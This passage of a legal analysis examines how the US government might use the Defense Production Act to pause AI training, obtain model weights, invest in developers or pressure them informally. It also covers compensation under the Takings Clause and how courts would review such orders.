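Under any reading of the statute, moving 30% of the world's AI computing power to one company would also control the general distribution of chips, so the president would need to make the section 101(b) findings. He could plausibly find that advanced chips are scarce and critical. He would have more trouble finding that national defense required OpenBrain to have half of them if the purpose was to let the company go slower. The best argument for that finding is that safety research and defensive work also need a great deal of computing power.

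The plan would also violate Commerce's fairness policy, since five companies would lose nearly all their computing power to a sixth. The president could have Commerce change the policy or could act without the department. But a court would probably require clearer authority than the word "allocate" for an order that picks an industry's winner.

Closing the trailing projects would present the president with the same difficulty as stopping a single training run, but across five projects and with no end date. He might not need to close them, because a company that has lost most of its chips cannot train a leading model. A lawful diversion of computing power could therefore achieve much of what an order to close them could not.

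### Pausing by agreement

The government can also request a pause without issuing an order under the Act. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had made such a request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses in existing methods. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings.

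A company can pause its own research, but if it agrees with a competitor that both will pause, it risks breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to limit output together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. A court could likewise reject a safety defense from developers that agreed to delay their models. An informal request from an agency would not give them a defense under the Act.

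Section 708 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors. The president must first find that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can then delegate the process to a Senate-confirmed official, who must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead. The official chairs the meetings, and both antitrust agencies attend. Each meeting requires a week's public notice and a full transcript, and is open to the public unless the subject falls under an exemption, such as the one for classified matters.

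The agreement takes effect only if the official certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably work. It lasts up to five years and can be renewed, but the government may end it at any time.

A company that follows the agreement has a defense to federal and state antitrust claims. It must prove that the agreement covered its conduct and that the government "authorized and actively supervised" the arrangement. The defense fails if an opponent shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Section 708 also gives a company a defense to breach of contract if carrying out the agreement in an emergency was the main cause of the breach.

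The Trump administration turned to this section in 2026 to get more weapons. In a memorandum of 11 June (Federal Register, 2026), Trump found that bottlenecks in the munitions industry might threaten national defense, and he delegated to Hegseth the power to sponsor agreements. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, told an audience that the aim was to let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The delegation covers agreements for national defense in general, but the finding is about munitions, so a president who wanted an agreement among AI developers should make a new finding.

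Section 708 appears to allow developers to use such an agreement to pause together. Its heading mentions "expansion of production capacity and supply", which fits the munitions plan, but under the operative text an agreement need only "help provide for the national defense". The text doesn't require the companies to increase production or the government to allocate anything. Section 708 is therefore a sounder basis than a directive for a pause on safety grounds.

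The attorney general's finding would be the hardest step. Shared safety tests or common security standards would harm competition less than a halt, so officials would have to explain why those were not enough. This would be easier for a narrow agreement, such as one to delay training runs above a certain size for 90 days while utilities repaired their systems. To meet the requirement of active supervision, officials would have to check compliance, perhaps by inspecting the records of large clusters. Participants must also be "reasonably representative" of the industry, which would make it harder for the two leading companies to agree on terms that suited only them.

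The normal procedure is also slow, taking at least ten days before officials can consult the companies. An official whose department had no rules for such agreements would have to publish some at least 30 days before they took effect. The president can personally waive the early consultation when an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". This helps after an attack has done damage, but not when test results are the only warning of one.

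Joining the agreement is voluntary, and a developer that stayed out could use the pause to overtake the others. Foreign developers would face no pressure from the U.S. government to join. The government might threaten to issue a directive to a developer that refused, but its lawyers would then have to defend the same doubtful reading of "allocate" that the agreement was meant to avoid.

If Congress lets most of the Act lapse on 11 December 2026, the president will lose the allocation power but could still sponsor a voluntary pause. According to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, sections 707 and 708 are among the few parts of the Act that do not expire. The Act's definition of "national defense" would expire with the other definitions, so any dispute over whether a pause served that purpose would depend on the ordinary meaning of the words.

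## Making a developer hand over a model

After a pause, the developer still has its model. Officials who distrust the developer, or who need the model on a classified network, might want it for themselves. They could mean four different things by "hand over":

- The developer runs the model for government users and keeps the weights.
- The developer licenses a copy of the weights. The government runs the copy on its own machines and, if the license allows, retrains it. The developer keeps selling the original.
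- The developer transfers ownership and can no longer use or sell the model without the government's permission.
- The government takes control of the company and directs its staff, chips and research.

Running the model is a service, which the government can usually secure with a priority order. The other three demands are for property. The government probably could not obtain the weights with a subpoena under Title VII, so it would need a power to take property or to compel a contract for it.

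### The lost power to requisition

Title II of the 1950 Act, which lapsed on 30 June 1953, would have been the obvious choice. Nicastro (2024), in testimony for the Congressional Research Service, traces its end to section 11 of the Act's 1953 amendments. Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials for defense if he determined that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that he had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms. He had to pay just compensation. To acquire real estate such as a factory, he had to use condemnation, the legal procedure for compulsory purchase.

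A president might try to seize a model without a statute authorizing it, as President Truman did with the steel industry while Title II was still in force. In late 1951 the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new contract. A federal wage board could not settle the dispute, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon needed steel. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep the mills running as managers for the United States.

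In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. His lawyers had called the Title II procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" and relied instead on his general constitutional powers. Justice Black, writing for the Court, found that no statute authorized the seizure. He also held that a president's command of the armed forces does not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize industries in such disputes but rejected the idea.

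### Jackson's three categories

Justice Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight" and must rely on his own constitutional powers. His power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had passed laws on taking industrial property and Truman had followed none of them.

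Title II no longer exists, so a president who seized a model today would not be bypassing it. His lawyers could argue that Congress has left the subject open, which would put him in the zone of twilight. The developer could reply that Congress granted this power for the Korean War, let it end, formally repealed it in 2009, and has renewed the rest of the Act dozens of times without restoring it. Congress also kept two narrower powers elsewhere in the U.S. Code. The *Utilization of industry* section, from the Selective Service Act of 1948, lets the president take over the plant of a firm that fails to fill a compulsory order for military goods. The *Industrial mobilization* section allows similar seizures when the country is at war or war is imminent.

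The developer has the better argument, although letting a power expire is not quite the same as forbidding it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court treated Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power as points on a spectrum. Even in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president would need some constitutional power of his own, and Justice Black found none that covered seizing the steel mills.

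Judges might be more willing to allow a seizure during an attack. When the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Burton stressed that the steel strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack". Justice Clark thought that where Congress had prescribed no procedure, the president's power would depend on how grave the emergency was. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Five of the nine justices therefore accepted, or at least left open, some power to seize property in a severe enough crisis. An AI-driven attack on the power grid might qualify, but the government would have to explain why it needed to hold the model's weights when the developer could run the model for it.

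A president would be much safer in Jackson's first category, where courts presume that a seizure is lawful. He would need a statute that authorizes the seizure, and Title I is the only part of the Act that might do so.

### A compelled license or sale

The government could write a contract for a copy of the weights, attach a priority rating and require the developer to accept it. In some ways this is easier to defend than forced retraining. The model already exists, and copying a file takes no research, so the developer is plainly "capable" of performing the contract. If the license allowed changes, government engineers could remove the model's refusals themselves, which would weaken the company's free speech claim because its staff would not have to do work they object to.

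The Act's original structure is the main obstacle to using Title I to make a developer hand over a model. If Title I let the president make anyone sell anything, Congress would hardly have needed Title II, which had stricter tests. The government can reply that Title I routinely makes companies give up property, since a firm that fills a rated order for masks no longer owns the masks. But those companies already sold masks. A rated order can make a steel company sell steel, whereas forcing it to sell its mill fell under Title II. The dispute is largely about whether model weights are more like a company's products or the facilities it uses to make them.

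If a developer sells only access to its model, the model's weights are more like a steel mill than the steel it makes, because they produce the answers that customers pay for. Unlike a mill owner who hands over the mill, the developer can keep using the original after delivering a copy. But a customer with its own copy no longer needs to buy from the developer, whereas a manufacturer that buys steel will soon need more.

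The Act's definitions leave open whether model weights are "products", though weights are probably not "technical information". The government can find support elsewhere in the U.S. Code, which defines "defense contractor" to include anyone who contracts to furnish "a critical technology". Congress therefore expected some defense contracts to be for technology itself, and the priority clause does not limit what a contract may be for.

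The government could also argue that sending the weights is a "service", because services include any effort needed for the "delivery" of an industrial resource. That reading is too broad, since handing over almost any industrial property would then count as a service.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a developer that has never licensed its weights could refuse the order on the grounds that it does not supply them or keeps them for its own use. A developer that had licensed copies to two cloud providers in the past two years would lose both grounds, and might have to accept rated orders for at least two more copies. It could still object to terms its other licensees do not get, such as a right to retrain the model. Commerce could override any of these refusals, but the developer could challenge that decision in court.

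The government's position would be strongest if it already had a copy of the model running on its own systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude. If the license expired during an emergency, an order to extend it would cover something the developer had already supplied. The government may also have paid for a model's development and obtained rights in it by contract. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) covers negotiating such contracts, for lawyers who advise companies new to defense work.

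A compelled transfer of ownership would be much harder to defend. The government needs only a copy to use a model, so taking away the developer's right to use the original would do nothing to put defense work first. It would mainly keep the model from everyone else, which amounts to requisition.

The Act's surviving titles give the government no basis for taking control of the company. Baker writes that news coverage in 2020 reinforced a belief that the Act is a way to "nationalize" industry. Title I does not let the president appoint a company's managers or take its shares, though the government can acquire shares by agreement.

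### Developers that publish their weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government can download them like anyone else. The license may forbid military use, but a separate federal law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use copyrighted works and patented inventions without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which an automated process produces. If it does not, the license would bind the government only if the government had accepted it as a contract. Section 1498 does not require anyone to deliver a copy, so the government cannot use it to obtain weights that a developer keeps secret.

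If the government wanted an unreleased model from a developer that usually publishes its weights, the developer would struggle to argue that it does not supply weights. A company that publishes small models and sells only access to its best one has a stronger argument, because it can say that it has never supplied weights of that kind. Even for a company that publishes everything, an order for an unfinished model would cover a model it had not yet decided to release.

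### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A developer that received a fair price under a compelled contract would have no further claim. If the price was too low, or the government took the weights without a contract, the developer could sue in the Court of Federal Claims for their value.

Secret weights probably count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had submitted to regulators, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. According to Lawfare, xAI has made a related argument against a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A developer would have a weaker takings claim if it relied on patents. Dolbow, in a paper on patent takings, finds the status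 of patents under the clause "surprisingly unsettled" and reports that the federal appeals court for patent cases has consistently rejected such claims.

The government would owe compensation even for temporary use. Justice Douglas wrote in *Youngstown* that it must pay for a plant it holds for only a week or a month. What officials called the transfer would matter little. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Somin argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of AI companies through a "one-time 50 percent tax" is a taking because it would give the government control of private property.

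The government might also give the weights to a rival developer to run for the military. Merrill's *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"* describes the dominant view that the Takings Clause forbids taking property for a private use. That rule would probably not protect the developer, because in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court let a city take homes and transfer them to private property developers for a public purpose.

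The weights would be hard to price. Courts usually ask what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller, and they measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Few companies have sold the full rights to a leading model, so a court would have few comparable sales to use.

Suppose a model cost $2 billion to train. Its developer expects to earn $3 billion in profit from it in the first six months, $2 billion in the next six and $1 billion in the six after that, when a successor will replace it. If the government took ownership on the first day, the developer would claim

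$3 billion + $2 billion + $1 billion = $6 billion,

less a discount for delay and risk. The government might offer $2 billion, the cost of training the model again, although the developer would lose sales while it did so. If the government waited six months, the developer's claim would fall to $3 billion.

A copy would cost the government much less. If the government used the copy only for its own work, the developer would keep its other customers and lose mainly the government's business. If that business would have earned $400 million in profit, a court might start from that figure when setting compensation. The loss would be far greater if someone stole the government's copy and published it, but to be compensated for that loss, the developer would have to show that the taking caused it.

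Two Supreme Court cases from 1949 would affect how much the government pays the developer. In *United States v. Cors*, the government requisitioned a tugboat during the Second World War, and the Court held that the owner could not collect extra value created by the government's own wartime demand. If an attack made a model indispensable, its developer likewise could not charge the government more for that reason. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*, the Army took over a laundry for more than three years, and the Court let the owner claim compensation for the customers it lost. A developer could make a similar claim if the government ran its company and subscribers left.

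### Why a claim for money does not stop the transfer

The Takings Clause would not let a developer keep its weights. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that an owner generally cannot block a taking that the law authorizes if the owner can sue for payment afterward. To stop the transfer, the developer would have to show that no law authorized it, as the steel companies did. The government argued that those companies should wait and sue for damages. Justice Black rejected this because earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an *unlawful* seizure, and because the companies' losses would be hard to measure.

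Waiting for a court ruling would hurt an AI developer more than it hurt the steel companies. Truman signed his order on 8 April, and the Court ruled 55 days later, on 2 June, after which the companies could take back their mills. A developer that won after 55 days could not be sure that officials had deleted every copy of its model, and the government might already have retrained the model and used it.

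Rozenshtein reports that a company resisting an order under the Act would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. If the order was for a model's weights, the developer would need the restraining order before handing them over.

### What a copy is worth without the company

To run a model, the government would also need the code that defines its structure, software to spread the work across many chips, and the chips themselves. If weights are a product, the code and software fit the Act's language on technical information "ancillary" to a product's use, so a contract could include them. The contract could also require technical support. The government could get the chips through rated orders to cloud providers.

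A copy of a model also becomes outdated quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading lab, calls access to an existing model "a depreciating asset". He expects it to fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter and, within a year, perhaps behind models that skilled hobbyists can run.

He thinks taking over the company would not solve this problem. Much of what a lab knows is in the heads of a few researchers, many of them rich and committed to a mission, and California's lack of noncompete agreements lets them move to a rival at will. In his scenario, forced changes to a model drive out senior safety researchers first. Investors then lower their valuation of the company because the government might requisition its technology, and officials end up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. The staff's reaction has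 some precedent. Business Law Today likens the Anthropic dispute to the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program that Google chose to leave in 2018 after employees protested.

jhallard's scenario is a thought experiment about a long struggle in which the government keeps wanting the newest model. In a 30-day emergency, a copy of the current model could find and help fix software flaws well before it became outdated. A government that also wanted the successor would need the people building it, and a rated order cannot make them stay.

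## Title III investment and pressure without a formal order

A government that wants a developer's next model needs the people building it, and they are more likely to stay if the company cooperates willingly. Title III lets officials pay for that cooperation. They can also hint at a Title I order and see what the company will agree to.

### What the government can offer

The U.S. Code's *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023) contains the Act's lending powers. The government can guarantee private loans for projects that banks would otherwise turn down, and it can lend directly, including to nonprofit research corporations. Both powers are for reducing shortfalls in things the national defense needs, and Congress must set aside money for the cost in advance.

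Section 303 covers most of the other tools. The president can buy a resource or critical technology item, or commit to buying it later. He can also pay to develop production capacity and support the "rapid transition of emerging technologies" from commercial research to defense, a clause that suits AI better than most of the Act. Subsidies are only for domestically produced materials, either to keep high-cost sources of raw material in business or to offset a temporary rise in transport costs, so an AI developer could hardly qualify.

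The president can also install government-owned equipment in a private plant and later sell it to the plant's owner. In return, the owner must indemnify the government against certain environmental claims by third parties.

A firm can decline all of this, so any control the government gains through Title III comes from conditions in a contract the firm chose to sign.

### Findings, the $50 million limit and the waiver

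Before signing a section 303 contract, the president must normally determine, personally and in writing, that the item is essential to the national defense, that American industry "cannot reasonably be expected to provide the capability" in time without help, and that the contract is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. The second finding would be difficult to make for a leading AI developer, which can raise enormous sums from private investors. It would be easier to make for something the market neglects, such as a model that repairs software for small water utilities.

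The president must also notify the congressional committees that oversee the Act. If total outstanding support for one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the president must wait 30 days after giving notice, and Congress must authorize the larger amount by law. At $3 an hour per chip, $50 million rents about 23,000 chips for 30 days, so most serious AI projects would exceed that amount.

The president can waive all of these requirements during any national emergency that he or Congress has declared, and the text does not require the emergency to be related to the shortfall. Without an emergency, he can waive them by personally determining that he must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service reports that presidents invoke the waiver fairly regularly. Biden did so in 2023 for certain supply chains, and Trump did so in each of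 a series of energy determinations in April 2026. Even with a waiver, agencies cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, because section 303 leaves the law forbidding this in force.

Oddly, a national emergency removes the findings required for a loan guarantee, while a direct loan requires those findings only during an emergency. Even in an emergency, the government may lend directly only when private lenders will not lend on reasonable terms. A guarantee would therefore probably be the quicker way to finance a data center in a crisis.

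### Where the money has gone

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020. Most of it was for the pandemic, including $10 billion from one 2021 law. For fiscal year 2027 alone, the Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for activities under the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, that includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

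In 2026, the Energy Department directed Title III money to fuel and electricity projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the awards came from $1 billion that Republicans put in the 2025 budget law. They include up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. None of these went to a chipmaker, a data center or an AI developer, although data centers may benefit from the extra power.

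The budget law did not restrict the $1 billion to energy, so a president could spend what is left on an AI emergency. At most $408 million will be left if the department pays those four awards in full. The money remains available until 30 September 2027, but the power to spend it under section 303 ends on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews Title III.

The government has used Title III for chips before. Congress raised the $50 million limit for radiation-hardened electronics, which satellites need, to $106 million in 2002 and to $200 million in 2003.

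### MP Materials and the dispute over shares

In July 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to invest in MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements in California. The company announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. Including warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price, the stake came to 15% and was expected to make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) describes the rest of the package, which included profit sharing, a price guarantee and an agreement to buy the company's output. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the deal partly an "aggressive application of existing law".

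MP Materials told securities regulators that the investment relied on section 303, which does not mention shares. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, thinks the wording is broad enough to cover them. The section lets the president "make provision" for purchases and for "the development of production capabilities", and it does not rule out taking shares if the company agrees.

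*Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) argues that the Pentagon's stakes are probably unlawful. Section 303 covers purchases of an "industrial resource", which the Act defines as materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment, so the Pentagon would have to describe raising capital as a service. Press also sees no sign that the president made the required findings or notified Congress, and writes that the government has never disclosed a waiver. Finally, he argues that if "make provision" in the 1950 Act already let the government acquire interests in companies, much of the requisition power in Title II would have been unnecessary.

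That last argument is weak, because requisition was for owners who refused to sell, and MP Materials was willing. A better argument is that Congress says so explicitly when it wants an agency to be able to buy shares. Harrell quotes a 2018 law that expressly lets the government's development finance agency buy equity as a minority investor, and the Council on Foreign Relations counts only a handful of agencies with that kind of authority. According to Press, the White House budget office asked Congress in 2025 to give the Pentagon the same power, but Congress did not grant it.

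The government's best reply is that funding a new magnet factory develops production capability, whatever the government receives in return. That argument would not justify buying existing shares from another investor, since none of the money would reach the factory.

The courts may never settle the question, because a company that has taken the money has little reason to sue, though Press thinks a competitor might. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, one of its suppliers, and a rival bidder could argue that the Pentagon cannot judge bids fairly when it owns part of one of the bidders. Congress may act first. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital limited power to buy shares, and a House bill would keep stakes acquired under the Act below 15%.

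### What a stake in an AI developer would buy

A similar stake in a leading AI developer would cost far more. If investors valued the developer at $500 billion, $400 million would buy 0.08% of it. A 15% stake would cost $75 billion, about two and a half times what the Pentagon requested for activities under the Act in fiscal year 2027.

If the government paid that much for ordinary voting shares, it could vote on directors and mergers, but it would need other shareholders' support to win. If the founders held shares with extra votes, the government's votes might not matter. It could also negotiate a board seat, and its director would hear early about training plans and safety tests. But that director would owe a duty to the company, and the other directors could outvote him. Shareholders also do not run a company day to day, so owning 15% would not let officials waive a usage restriction,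 retrain a model, stop a training run or take a copy of the weights.

To get any of those things, the government would have to write them into the investment agreement. The "golden share" it received in U.S. Steel in 2025 is a useful model. Harrell writes that it reportedly gives the government a permanent say in decisions such as moving the company's legal home abroad or reducing planned investments. The government obtained the share while reviewing a Japanese company's takeover, and it could not use that route with an AI developer unless a foreign buyer was involved. But a developer that wanted the money could agree to similar vetoes, perhaps over licensing its weights abroad or starting a training run above a certain size. The government's power would then come from the contract, so the size of its stake would hardly matter.

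The First Amendment limits these conditions somewhat. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the rule controlled what the groups said outside the program. If training a model is speech, the government could set terms for a model it pays for, but it would have more trouble requiring the developer to train all its other models the same way.

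Government-owned chips might give officials more control than shares would. If the government installed 20,000 of its own chips in a developer's data center, its agreement with the developer could reserve them for defensive work and let officials switch them off. That would avoid the dispute over whether "allocate" can mean "prohibit", though the developer could keep training on its own chips.

### An unused power as leverage

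A company may also make concessions because it fears an order. Writing about Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that a potential power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty might itself be the point.

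Even a legally doubtful order can be an effective threat. Suppose an order would cost a developer $400 million, and its executives see a 30% chance that the government would issue the order and a court would uphold it. The expected loss is

0.3 × $400 million = $120 million.

If officials want a concession that would cost $50 million, the company saves money by agreeing, even though the order would probably never take effect.

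A company weighs government pressure differently when officials ask for something it considers essential, as Anthropic's refusal showed. Threats also draw political opposition. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the Act to "extort American companies". She warned that turning the Act against them would destroy bipartisan support for a strong Act, which the government needs whenever the law comes up for renewal.

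### The Nvidia report

A possible threat reported in November 2026 had much less to do with defense production. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump pressed for his return. On 25 November, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act as leverage over the board. Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026) summarizes the Post's account, which relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also took part.

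The Pentagon denies this. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes an official, also unnamed, who said the conversations "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal.

Even if the Post is right, its account shows only that officials discussed the idea, not that they made a threat. It was unclear whether the idea reached Trump, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat. Huang's return is therefore poor evidence that this kind of pressure works.

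The Act gives the president no power to choose a company's chief executive. An administration official told the Post that the government could act less directly and "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which might reduce its profits. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law does not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would be more effective. He is probably right about the law, because the Commerce Department's rules forbid buyers from ordering more than they need. The orders might also hurt Nvidia less than officials hoped, because it could charge the government what it charges comparable customers.

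Officials could try the same approach on an AI developer to get something they could not lawfully order. If they wanted a pause, they might mention rated orders that would take up much of the developer's computing power, or a burdensome survey under section 705, and ask whether the company would rather pause voluntarily. If it agreed, a court would have no order to review. Harrell similarly argues that some companies may hand over equity stakes under duress but are unlikely to sue once they have formally consented.

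In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech. The ruling would help a developer that officials had threatened over its public criticism more than it would help one they had pressed to delay a product.

A developer that gives in to informal pressure might also be liable to its customers. Section 707 may protect a company that acts on an informal request for priority, as in the *Eastern Air Lines* case, but a developer that paused after a hint about unrelated orders would struggle to show that it had complied with anything the Act authorizes.

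## Emergency declarations, court review and the bill to amend the Act

A developer can refuse an informal request and wait for the government's response. Refusing a formal order is a crime, however, and the developer may have only days or hours to get a court to block the order. Whether the developer succeeds depends partly on what the president had to establish before issuing it.

### What a declared emergency changes

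The president does not need to declare an emergency to use Title I. Section 101(a) depends on what he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense, and the Pentagon places rated orders every year without one. The Roosevelt Institute notes that the Act is not limited to wartime, so a developer could not defeat an order by showing that the country was at peace.

A declaration matters more under Title III, where it lets the president waive the required findings and the $50 million limit. The president would declare the emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define an emergency. He must name the laws he plans to use, and the emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the president can veto. An AI crisis might not require a new declaration, since President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks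 in 2015 and later presidents have renewed it.

A declaration can also help the government defend a Title I order. On 13 March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the oil company Sable to restart a California pipeline system, according to the Energy Department's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (2026) reported that the government relied on both the Act and an energy emergency Trump had declared. That emergency dated from January 2025, according to the National Law Review, so government lawyers could show that the president had identified the problem long before the dispute.

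### The first day of a disputed order

Suppose the Commerce Department serves two orders on an AI developer at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The first is a directive to stop a training run on 100,000 chips for 30 days. The second is an emergency rated order for a copy of a finished model's weights. The developer has 12 hours to accept it and must deliver the copy by 5 p.m. on Wednesday.

Commerce did not have to warn the developer or hold a hearing. Section 709 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4559) exempts officials from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual requirements for rules and hearings. New regulations under the Defense Production Act still usually need 30 days of public comment, but an agency can issue temporary ones immediately when the need is urgent. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes an Interior Department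 rule from early December that took effect on publication, while the department was still seeking comments.

If the developer willfully ignores either order, it risks prosecution under section 103 (50 U.S.C. 4513), and its executives risk prison. Section 103 sets a maximum fine of $10,000, but a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, raises the limit for a crime of this grade to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. A court can instead fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the crime, which could be a large sum for a developer that kept training a valuable model.

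The word "willfully" gives the developer's executives some protection. In criminal law it usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive who refused to comply on a lawyer's advice that the Act does not cover weights might therefore have a defense, though few would want to rely on it before a jury.

A prosecution would take months and would not deliver the weights, so the government would more likely seek an injunction. Section 706 (50 U.S.C. 4556) lets the government seek one as soon as it believes a company is about to disobey. Under the section, a court "shall" grant the injunction once the government shows a violation. But in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court read almost identical wording in a wartime price-control law as leaving judges free to refuse. The developer could also argue that there was no violation because the Act did not authorize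 the order.

That argument would not excuse the developer from obeying an injunction while it appealed. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld criminal contempt convictions against a coal union and its president for ignoring a restraining order. It reasoned that they had to obey even a mistaken order until a court overturned it.

The developer would therefore probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein notes courts can sometimes grant within days. It would tell Commerce in writing that it was complying only because of the penalties, so that nobody could later describe its compliance as consent. It could also ask Commerce for an exception for unusual hardship, but under the department's rules it would have to keep complying while it waited.

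### What a court can review

The exemption in section 709 covers agency procedure but not the separate part of the Administrative Procedure Act on lawsuits. A developer could therefore ask a court to set aside Commerce's orders as arbitrary or beyond the department's authority.

A developer would have a harder time challenging the orders in court if the president signed them himself. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts cannot review how he uses discretion that a statute leaves to him. The developer could still sue the officials who carried out the orders and argue that no law authorized the orders, as the steel companies did when they sued Truman's commerce secretary.

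The closest precedent on the word "deems" is *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The law in that case let the CIA director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" in the interests of the United States. The Supreme Court said that this wording "fairly exudes deference" and that it gave judges no standard for deciding whether a dismissal was necessary. But the Court let the employee, who said the agency had dismissed him for being gay, pursue his constitutional claims.

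If a court followed that approach, it would probably refuse to decide whether national defense required the weights or the pause. It would still decide whether "allocate" can mean "prohibit" and whether the Act lets the government compel a contract for weights, because those questions concern what the president may do. It would also hear claims about free speech and the taking of property.

A developer might also challenge the government's motives. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the commerce secretary's stated reason for it appeared contrived. If internal messages showed that officials had ordered a pause to punish a developer or help its rival, a judge could set the order aside on similar grounds. Courts have been less willing to question a president's motives. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme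 Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite Trump's hostile statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security justification.

Judges generally defer most to the government's predictions about danger. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales, and gave great weight to senior officers' view that sailors needed realistic exercises. A judge would probably give similar weight to an intelligence official who testified that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals. But the tariff ruling shows that the Court can defer to the government on the danger and still decide for itself whether a statute grants the power the government claims.

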